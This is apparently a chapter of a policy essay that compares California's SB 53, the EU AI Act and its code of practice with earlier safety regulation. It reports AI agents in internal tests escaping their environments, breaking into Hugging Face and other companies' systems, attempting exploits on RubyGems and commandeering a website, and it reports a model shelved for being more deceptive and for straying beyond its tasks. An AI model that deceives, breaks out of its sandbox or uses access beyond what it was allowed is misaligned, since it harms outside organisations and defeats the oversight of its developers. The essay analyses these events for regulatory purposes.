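California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. The heading does not cite SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a reader's summary of the complaint, lists claims under these two laws and none under SB 53.

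Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its precautions. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI has not accepted this account. Its spokesperson said that the suit singled the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

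Two of the allegations resemble duties in SB 53. Bonta says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework. He also says that the company's statements about safety were misleading, and SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. He may have avoided SB 53 because he would have had to prove what an ambiguous framework required, or that a statement had not been reasonable and made in good faith. He may also have preferred the older laws' remedies. Both explanations are guesses, but each fits what he asked for.

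Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to end the practices, fix the nuisance and surrender any profits from them. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that he is also seeking $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law by each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its company. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would come to

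*80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000,*

which is less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count many more violations, for instance one for every customer misled. Even so, the order to change how OpenAI tests its models is likely to matter more than the fines. It would also come closer to regulating conduct than anything in SB 53.

Other plaintiffs have relied on older law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. Florida, Texas and a group of eight other states have also sued OpenAI. Most of those states focus on harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Vinyas, while Bonta treats the public and the owners of the attacked systems as the victims.

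These suits weaken the claim that a thin safety law leaves a state helpless. California could act because it already had broad laws against deception and public nuisance, and because the Attorney General can issue subpoenas. But it used the older laws only after an attack on another company. SB 53 was supposed to give officials earlier warning of such dangers, but in this case the information came from the victim, OpenAI's own announcements and an investigation that Bonta says the company resisted.

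### What developers did without being told

Some of the year's most consequential decisions went beyond what SB 53 plainly required. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its assigned tasks.

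SB 53 could have required OpenAI to give up the planned release only if the company's own framework already required it. Giving up a release is expensive, so the decision is much better evidence of substantive restraint than a new policy document would be.

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the Hugging Face attack, though the law did not require it to, and its leaders have since called for strengthening SB 53. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that only its own staff use. SB 53 requires only confidential summaries of risk assessments for such models.

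The same decisions make it hard to tell what SB 53 itself has achieved. OpenAI shelved its model two months after the attack, while Bonta was investigating and the company faced intense public criticism. By then, European rules on safety frameworks also applied to the company. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for slower development, and customers had their own reasons to avoid a model that exceeded its instructions. Outsiders can't tell from the cancelled release whether OpenAI would have made the same decision in a state with no AI law or whether SB 53 was one of its concerns.

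Comparing companies doesn't isolate the effect of SB 53. Bennear could estimate the effect of pollution-planning laws because she could compare thousands of plants in states with and without such laws. SaferAI found only twelve frameworks to score, and SB 53 covers all the largest American developers. A rise in their scores next year could reflect SB 53, the European rules, the Hugging Face attack or competition for cautious customers.

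Anthropic's compliance framework is easier to trace to SB 53, because the company wrote it to meet the law's requirements. But Anthropic said much of the framework evolved from practices it had "followed for years".

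## The EU AI Act: self-assessment, the code of practice and delay

The large American developers must also obey the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies to companies anywhere that put AI on the EU market. The Act has two sets of rules. One covers "high-risk" systems, which are sold for sensitive uses such as screening job applicants or marking exams. Most providers (the companies that develop these systems and put them on the market) will certify their own systems, and none has to do so before December 2027. The other set covers general-purpose AI models and already applies. Its duties for the most capable models are brief, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them.

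### How a provider decides that its system is exempt

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of use, including education, employment and the administration of justice. A system with a listed use counts as high-risk unless its provider can rely on Article 6(3). According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, this provision exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

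The provider first checks whether the system profiles people, which means automatically evaluating something about them, such as their reliability or performance at work. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. If the system doesn't, the provider checks whether it meets at least one of four conditions.

| Condition | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Files job applications by vacancy number |
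| It improves work that a person has already finished | Corrects the grammar in a manager's written assessment |
| It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result | Flags marks that depart from a teacher's usual grading |
| It prepares for an assessment | Translates certificates before a recruiter reads them |

The provider then writes down why the system qualifies and registers it in an EU database. It must show this assessment to national authorities on request, but nobody has to approve the assessment before the system goes on sale. If an authority disagrees, it can make the provider follow the high-risk rules, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them.

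"Materially influencing" is about as vague as "substantially assist" in New York City's hiring law, but the rule on profiling closes much of the loophole. Under the EU Act, a program that scores applicants is profiling them, however little weight an employer gives the score. Although it won't reveal providers that never registered, the database should also help outsiders find those that have claimed the exemption, which New York's law gave them no way to do.

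In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on these decisions. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, warns companies to recheck any system they had ruled out as high-risk because it "only ranks, filters, or prepares inputs for a human decision". But according to Modulos, another vendor, the draft says the list is meant to spare most systems in the listed areas "unnecessary regulatory burdens".

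### Internal control and the missing standards

A provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For seven of the eight areas, it checks its own compliance through the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation to decide whether the AI system does too, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical appliances sold in the EU.

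Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that no public authority evaluates or authorises the system before it goes on the market. Boeing's engineers at least had to act for a regulator that could take the work back. National authorities can inspect an AI system once it is on the market, so officials may eventually read the provider's paperwork. The exception to self-assessment is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where an independent body must assess the system unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards. A provider that has done so may use internal control instead.

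These are called harmonised standards, and they matter in every area because the Act's own requirements are so general. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that it has met the requirements the standard covers, and an authority that doubts this has to show why. This resembles the deference Lauren Edelman found among American judges, but European lawmakers chose this approach openly, and the Commission can decline to give a poor standard legal effect.

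The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint AI committee draws its experts from national standards organisations, and many of those experts work for companies. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, warn that industry's role in writing standards could dilute the Act. Companies have knowledge that officials lack, but they also benefit from a standard that describes what they already do.

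The standards are late; the Commission had to revise its original deadline, and work continued into 2026. The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but on 29 June that year the Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments that postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, such as machinery, that other EU safety laws cover, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

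A fair argument for the delay is that, without standards, a careful provider could spend heavily on documentation and then find it had guessed wrong. A careless provider could also argue that nobody had told it what "appropriate" meant. But the Act let the Commission write common specifications itself if the standards bodies failed to deliver. Lawmakers gave everyone more time instead, so for those 16 months companies that sell hiring software do not have to comply with the strictest part of the Act. The delay also means that nobody can yet say whether these rules make such software safer.

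### What happened when researchers certified their own system

The best available evidence on self-certification is a trial reported in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026), in which the researchers certified a program that recognises emotions in faces. The program came from an art installation that uses a webcam to change a film according to the viewer's expression. Emotion recognition is on the high-risk list, so a work of art can raise the same legal questions as a commercial product.

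Because there was no complete set of European standards, the researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. In earlier work they had assessed the original program mostly from its documents, but they couldn't fix the faults they found because nobody was developing the software any more. This time they rebuilt the program, assessed it, fixed the faults they found and assessed it again.

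The first assessment showed that the data contained too little information on race and age to check whether the program worked equally well for everyone. The researchers adapted the datasets, and technical testing then exposed further problems with consistency and the testing procedures. The final version was more accurate and reliable, and it met the catalogue's criteria for fairness and reliability.

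That counts against treating self-assessment as a formality. The questions led the researchers to look for something they had not measured, much as planning laws led factory managers to look for waste. But the researchers had no product to sell and no launch date, and they had chosen the project to learn about certification. A company in a hurry could answer the same questions less honestly. Even the researchers covered only two of the catalogue's six subjects and, because they ran out of time, left out others that carried a similar level of risk. They concluded that the exercise was good preparation but could not establish legal compliance. Since emotion recognition falls under biometrics, a company selling this program without harmonised standards would need an independent body to assess it.

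### Four short duties and a long code

The rules for general-purpose models apply regardless of a model's intended use. The heaviest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties, which the code of practice describes in more detail. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of the code, and the final version appeared in July 2025. The table draws on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and, for incidents, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

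| Duty in the Act | What the code adds |
|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour | Lighter tests at set points during development, a full assessment before release, and outside evaluators unless an exception applies |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Defined tiers of risk, criteria for what is acceptable, and the safeguards needed at each tier |
| Report serious incidents | Deadlines that depend on severity, such as two days for an incident that affects critical infrastructure |
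| Protect the model and its equipment from attack | A security goal that names the kinds of attacker the safeguards must withstand |

A signatory writes its own safety framework, as it would in California, but the code leaves it less room to be vague. The framework has to be "state-of-the-art", which gives the regulator an outside standard to compare it with. In it, the company must justify its criteria for acceptable risk and estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next tier. If the company finds a model's risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

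The weak point is that the company proposes the criteria, so it could set its limit just above the risk of whatever it plans to release. But it must give an unredacted copy of the framework to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming the framework, and must confirm it at least two weeks before release. Officials should therefore have about a week to read it before the public can use the model, though the code doesn't require the company to wait for their approval.

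The company also has to check at least once a year whether its framework is still adequate, and list any times it failed to follow it. An incident or near miss that casts doubt on the framework, even one at another company with a similar model, should prompt an earlier review. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the code, so these promises apply to them in addition to the frameworks that California enforces.

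### How outside testing acquired two exceptions

The drafters published the first version of the code in November 2024. It included a commitment to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and outside evaluators, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included an exception to outside assessment before release for models that could be "deemed sufficiently safe". The drafters had also dropped the indicators for measuring a company's performance, and warned that the final version would not restore them.

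The final code requires providers to use independent evaluators unless their model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or they can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The first exception spares a company pointless work when it releases a slightly cheaper version of an old model. But a provider relies partly on benchmark results to show that the exception applies, and two models with the same scores can differ in ways the benchmarks don't measure. Google relied on similar reasoning in its dispute over Deep Think. The provider also makes the comparison itself, so the exception appeals most to companies that have little interest in finding out what has changed.

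The second exception reflects a shortage of organisations that can test for biological or cyber risks. But the company sets the fee, the schedule and the confidentiality terms, and qualified evaluators may turn down the job if it offers them only four days and no right to publish. The AI Office decides whether such an offer counts as a reasonable effort, and no public rulings yet show how strict it will be.

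The final text still gives evaluators who are admitted a good deal of access, so the drafting did not steadily weaken the requirements. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, an evaluator might learn only that the model refuses dangerous questions, not whether it could answer them. Industry commenters on an earlier draft had complained that such access went far beyond existing practice. They also opposed reviewing the framework every six months, and the final interval is twelve months.

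### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the code's signatories. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It considered the copyright rules overreach and thought other parts of the code would harm innovation. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code might slow AI development in Europe.

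Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, made the opposite complaint, accusing the Commission of giving large developers privileged access to the drafting and letting them weaken the text. Both complaints can be true, because lobbying can weaken a document that still requires more than a company wants to do. The changes to outside testing suggest that this happened.

Signing the code gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as a presumption of conformity, like the one that comes with a harmonised standard. Under the code's own text, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that refuses to sign, such as Meta, has the same four duties and must show by other means that it meets them. It can avoid the code's details only if the Commission accepts a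 less demanding reading of Article 55.

### More than the American states require

On most points, the European rules require more of a frontier developer than the three state laws do, especially if the developer has signed the code.

| Subject | EU Act and code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Written criteria with reasons, and more safeguards if the risk exceeds them | A description of the developer's approach |
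| Outside testing of models | Expected before release, with two exceptions | A description of how the developer uses third parties |
| Framework that officials receive | Complete | Usually the published version, with redactions |
| Power over a model on the market | The Commission can have it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | No equivalent |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

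The US states are stricter in some ways. They require developers to publish their frameworks, while signatories of the EU code have to publish only summaries, and only where that helps reduce risk. Illinois will also have an outside auditor check whether a developer kept its promises, whereas in Europe the company checks this itself.

The difference in fines is large enough to change the cost inequality. Take the developer in the California example, which could save $20 million by skipping the tests it had promised, and give it an annual turnover of $10 billion. The maximum European fine is

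*0.03 × $10 billion = $300 million,*

so skipping the tests stops paying once the chance of that fine exceeds 20 ÷ 300, or about 7 percent. In California, a single violation would still have been profitable if the developer was certain to be caught. The Commission may of course impose much less than the maximum. And because the code is voluntary, it would have to prove that skipping the tests breached the Act itself.

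### Which incidents count as serious

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only the EU and China had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. The EU requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, and the Commission has issued a reporting form.

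Lawmakers borrowed the definition of a serious incident from the rules for AI systems. The incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition suits a medical device or a program that denies people benefits better than it suits a frontier model, because the most informative events with a frontier model may be those in which it escapes its test environment and does little damage. If agents escaped and exchanged messages on someone's website for a weekend, it would be hard to identify a serious harm, even though the developer would have learned something alarming about its controls.

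In 2026, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, although California had found the same attack too minor for its own law. The European definition covers damage to property and rights, so an incident can qualify even if nobody is hurt. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company filed nothing about an episode in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online library of software. Independent security researchers made that episode public and said the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks. It also filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into a message board.

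Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, and notes that the law doesn't make clear how serious an incident must be. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, goes further and treats the RubyGems report as one the Act required. That is doubtful on OpenAI's account, since retrieving public information harms nobody. The researchers describe an attempted attack, but a failed attempt may not meet the definition either. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

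The code fixes some of this. Signatories have promised to report cyber incidents, and they must take near misses into account when they review their frameworks. A company can therefore change its framework after a near miss, which the AI Office will see, without filing an incident report. As Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script*, companies still largely decide what to report, when and how.

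### The first investigations and the exemption for research

The duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that would carry out the evaluations had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FAA had more people overseeing Boeing alone. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the legal powers it needed but lacked resources, expertise and political backing.

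The Commission first asked more than 30 providers for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were under scrutiny because their agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Its questions covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of. These questions would be easy for a company with good safeguards to answer, but hard for one with only a well-written framework.

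In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during internal tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around the moment when a company places something on the market. An unreleased model is not yet a product in that sense. The exemption also protects laboratories doing ordinary research, few of which would want to clear every experiment with EU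 regulators.

The Commission considers that the duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The code supports this, because signatories accept that they should manage risks during development. But a voluntary code can't extend the Act, so the Commission needs an argument based on the Act itself. One is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the test involved Hugging Face, a real company. OpenAI could reply that it had meant the test to stay inside a closed environment. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the incidents as failures to assess risk properly during internal research. That looks more promising where the company later released the model, since it then had a duty to have understood the risks.

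Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedy is to recall a dangerous model from the market, which does nothing about a model that was never released. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down the model and was now using another. He wanted regulators to specify what they could require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has fixed its safeguards. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also happened in testing, so if the exemption holds, the European rules will be weakest at the stage where developers have so far lost control of their models.

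## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether weak laws grow stronger

The EU Act's exemption for research may leave a gap like the one in the old section 112, which did not regulate unlisted pollutants. Other laws covered the danger but required little. The table compares nine sets of rules, with the two halves of the EU Act listed separately. They include the state pollution-planning laws, which worked better than most.

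| Rules | Who decides coverage | Who writes the standard | Who checks | What triggers a penalty | What firms did | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic air pollutants, 1970–1990 | EPA, by listing | EPA | EPA | Exceeding a limit, if EPA had set one | Little, since EPA regulated only seven pollutants | Probably small |
| Pathogen research, 2017–2025 | The funding agency | The health department | An expert group, after a referral | Breaking the terms of a grant | Agencies referred four projects | Unknown |
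| Boeing 737 MAX | The FAA, for every airliner | The FAA | Mostly Boeing employees | Breaching a certification rule | Boeing changed MCAS without reassessing it | 346 deaths in two crashes |
| Offshore spill plans | Federal rules, for every operator | The agency lists the contents, the company writes the plan | The agency | Lacking an approved plan | Bought near-identical plans | Skimmers recovered 3 or 4 percent of the Macondo oil |
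| State pollution-planning laws | State law | The plant | Anyone, through public release figures | Lacking a plan | Wrote plans and often changed processes | About 30 percent less reported pollution for some six years |
| New York City hiring law | The employer | The city, with no failing score | An auditor the employer hires | A missing audit, summary or notice | 18 of 391 employers posted an audit | Unknown |
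| California's SB 53 | Computing and revenue thresholds | The developer | The Attorney General | Breaking the framework, a false statement or an unreported incident | Published frameworks, mostly in loose wording | Unknown |
| EU high-risk systems | The provider | Private standards bodies | Mostly the provider | A breach that an authority finds | Nothing due before December 2027 | None yet |
| EU general-purpose models | Mainly a computing threshold | The Act, a voluntary code and the developer | The AI Office and outside evaluators | A breach of the Act | Most large developers signed the code | Unknown |

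The best-supported entries in the last column are based on accidents, except those for the planning laws, which are based on yearly pollution figures. For five of the nine cases, nobody can yet say whether the danger fell.

### Which features made symbolic compliance cheap

Without the planning laws there are eight cases. The next table counts how many of them share each of four features.

| Feature | Cases | Count |
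|---|---|---|
| Somebody with a stake in the answer decides whether the rule applies or has been met | Pathogen research, 737 MAX, New York City, California, both EU regimes | 6 |
| The main test is vague or missing | Pathogen research, New York City, California, both EU regimes | 5 |
| Most of the duty is to produce a document | Spill plans, New York City, California | 3 |
| Penalties are small beside what the firm saves | 737 MAX, New York City, California | 3 |

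Most of these cases are well known because something went wrong, and two come from the same Act. The ranking shows only how common each feature is among them, and a feature near the bottom could do more damage than one at the top. California's low fines, for example, can make skipping tests profitable even when detection is certain.

Two cases don't fit. The old section 112 had none of the four features, at least as EPA read it, and failed because the agency avoided listing pollutants that it thought it would have to ban. The planning laws had at least two of the features, since they set no emission limit and mainly required a document, yet reported pollution fell. A firm that can comply with cheap paperwork can stop there, but it may go further if the real change pays for itself, as it probably did for some of those plants.

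### Why rare disasters hide empty compliance

Laws against rare disasters lack the yearly figures that could expose a useless pollution plan. Suppose a legislature wanted to show, from the safety record alone, that a developer's chance of causing a catastrophe was below one in 1,000 a year. If the chance were exactly one in 1,000, the probability of *n* quiet years in a row would be

*0.999ⁿ,*

which doesn't fall to 5 percent until *n* is about 3,000. Five equally safe developers could supply those years between them in six centuries, if AI stayed the same throughout. Until then, an empty framework can look as good as an excellent one.

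Irreversible harm makes this worse. Congress wrote the oil spill law after the Exxon Valdez ran aground and tightened aircraft certification after two crashes. Waiting for disasters is a terrible way to learn, but people could still correct the rules afterward. An engineered pandemic might be the first clear proof that the safety framework meant to prevent it was empty.

Near misses are more frequent than catastrophes, so they can supply some of the missing information. OpenAI described about 80 losses of control to California's investigators, none with a reported death. If these were similar, independent events, the same arithmetic rules out only a chance of death above about 3.7 percent per incident. That isn't very reassuring, but it is far more than anyone can learn from counting catastrophes. Regulators would miss this evidence under a law that requires reports only when someone is injured.

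Frequent harm is no guarantee of feedback either, as New York City's unpublished hiring audits show.

### Compliance work inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on what AI companies do about such rules. It reviews 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on the fairness, privacy, safety and transparency of AI. Early studies often describe individuals testing for bias on their own initiative, while later ones describe dedicated staff, internal audits and regular documentation.

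But more than 120 of the 161 studies report that companies give this work lower priority than building AI products. Staff said they had too little time and too few colleagues, and some feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues warn that the new roles and committees could become the kind of symbolic compliance Lauren Edelman described. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics work in industry, also concludes that AI policy is subject to legal endogeneity.

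According to the review, companies also often wrote policies and hired people because they expected a law, before anyone could enforce it. This is encouraging for legislators, but a comparison that starts on the day a law takes effect would miss it.

The review has serious limits for frontier AI. Most of its evidence comes from interviews with employees, and only two of the 161 papers used controlled experiments. Nine papers included participants from Asia. Most studied older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the organizations that researchers still need to study.

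A much smaller study shows how one law can produce both kinds of compliance in the same office. In *Engaged AI Governance*, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026) presented 14 requirements from the EU AI Act at a 90-minute workshop at a start-up with about ten developers. Eight staff decided what to do about each requirement and judged how much good it would do.

They welcomed the duty to keep logs because they already wanted a better way to trace faults that customers reported. "Now we can trace exactly what happened," one engineer said after they installed the software. The duty to tell users they were dealing with AI added almost nothing, since the product already did so. They thought technical documentation and formal risk management took a lot of effort for little benefit and mainly served auditors. Seven of the eight agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and money.

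The first author was the company's AI governance officer, and its products were not high-risk, so the staff were preparing for rules that did not yet bind them. Eight people at one firm can't show how common these attitudes are. Still, the pattern resembles what happened under the pollution-planning laws, where firms did more when they saw a benefit for themselves. Drafters face a hard problem because outsiders need the documents that these engineers saw as a chore.

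Outside checks also have problems. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK. Ten described having to rely on "blind faith" that other companies complied, five thought fines were too low or not effective enough, and two mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks and included no machine-learning engineers.

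In *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), 15 survey respondents described their work on rules such as the EU AI Act. Nearly half spent less than ten hours a month on this work. Four in five worried about legal liability if they failed to comply, and two thirds worried about their reputation. These worries give some support to the idea that companies have stronger reasons to obey than a small fine alone would give them.

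Public documents give a less favorable picture. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found 1,394 description pages on Hugging Face that named the Act. In 1,128 of them, or 81 percent, the mention was a short statement of who was responsible for compliance, with nothing about how anyone complied. Assigning responsibility to someone else takes about as little effort as any compliance work can. Some publishers may have complied without naming the Act, and nobody checked whether the statements were true.

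### Does a weak law lead to a stronger one?

Supporters of light laws can accept much of this and reply that a first law is only a beginning. It gives officials some experience and produces evidence for the next law. Critics fear that it will use up the political will for a second one.

Singer and colleagues take the supporters' side, writing that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They credit it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. Illinois is the better example because, about ten months after Newsom signed SB 53, the state had a law that copied most of the bill and added a yearly outside audit.

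California has since taken steps toward audits of its own. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), one law signed in September sets criteria for designating organisations that verify AI systems. Another creates a register of auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from conducting certain audits after that. Neither requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor, but a later law could do so more easily once the register exists.

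It is less clear that SB 53 caused any of this. SB 1047 had included audits in 2024. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, noted less than two months after SB 53 became law that legislators in Illinois and Michigan had already introduced bills with audits. New York moved in the opposite direction when Governor Hochul cut a stricter bill back to something close to California's text. She might have weakened it anyway, but California's law gave her a ready-made replacement.

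The history of section 112 is also mixed. Congress repaired the law in 1990, but only after twenty years in which most toxic pollutants went unregulated under it. The 1970 text was stricter on paper than the 1990 standards based on the cleanest plants, so this was not a lenient law that became stricter.

The 1989 inventory of toxic releases is more encouraging, since Congress acted the year after it appeared. Environmental groups were already asking for a new approach, so the inventory was not the only cause. It is still the closest precedent for what SB 53's supporters hope will happen. But the inventory reported quantities that anyone could compare between plants, and SB 53 has no such common measure.

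### OpenAI's request for stricter rules

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to tighten SB 53. It was the first major AI developer to do so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

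The request was a big change for OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework, found the company's claim to have supported the law "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release. The legislative session ended ten days later, leaving little time to amend the law.

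Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI software company AI Squared, said that having to add staff and technology could protect established developers from new competitors. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that large firms could absorb compliance costs more easily than young ones. Kimura saw no contradiction in also thinking the protections might be necessary.

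Whether the amendment would burden small start-ups depends on how California would write it. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small start-up would pay nothing extra unless legislators extended the new duties to it. A large rival of OpenAI with poor monitoring would pay a good deal. That would give OpenAI an advantage, but a safety law is also meant to make careless developers spend more on safety.

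The request does suggest one way weak laws could grow stronger. A company that has already paid for a safeguard has a reason to support a law requiring it, because complying will cost the company little and its competitors more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs wrote that the company already monitored the full activity of its Astra model. He endorsed four more California bills, including both audit laws, and said OpenAI had changed its mind about some of them because of recent jumps in AI's abilities.

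But this process would raise the law's requirements only to what the leading companies were already doing. It would also depend on a leading company first having a reason to adopt the safeguard. OpenAI's reasons seem to have been the attack and its models' new abilities, neither of which had anything to do with SB 53.

### How a first law could become a ceiling

Critics worry most that Congress will copy SB 53 into a federal law, which could override state laws. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend SB 53 as AI changes, but Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree that it should. ARI therefore called SB 53 a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. If Congress adopted SB 53's text and barred states from going further, Illinois's audit requirement would no longer apply.

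Lehane wants the states to converge on common safeguards that Congress can then adopt, though he says this should not freeze the requirements. But Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, recalled in August that some of the companies now asking for regulation had tried to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier. At the end of September, AI executives met President Trump and endorsed industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

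A light law can also get weaker if nobody changes it. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 as a first step but points out that the computing needed for a given ability has often halved every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched four years later with an eighth as many, and the newer model would fall below the law's threshold, which only the legislature can change. The largest models would probably stay covered, since developers keep increasing the computing they use.

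A weak law can also falsely reassure the public. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed, also relies on a computing threshold, so his objection applies to it too. He has acknowledged that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

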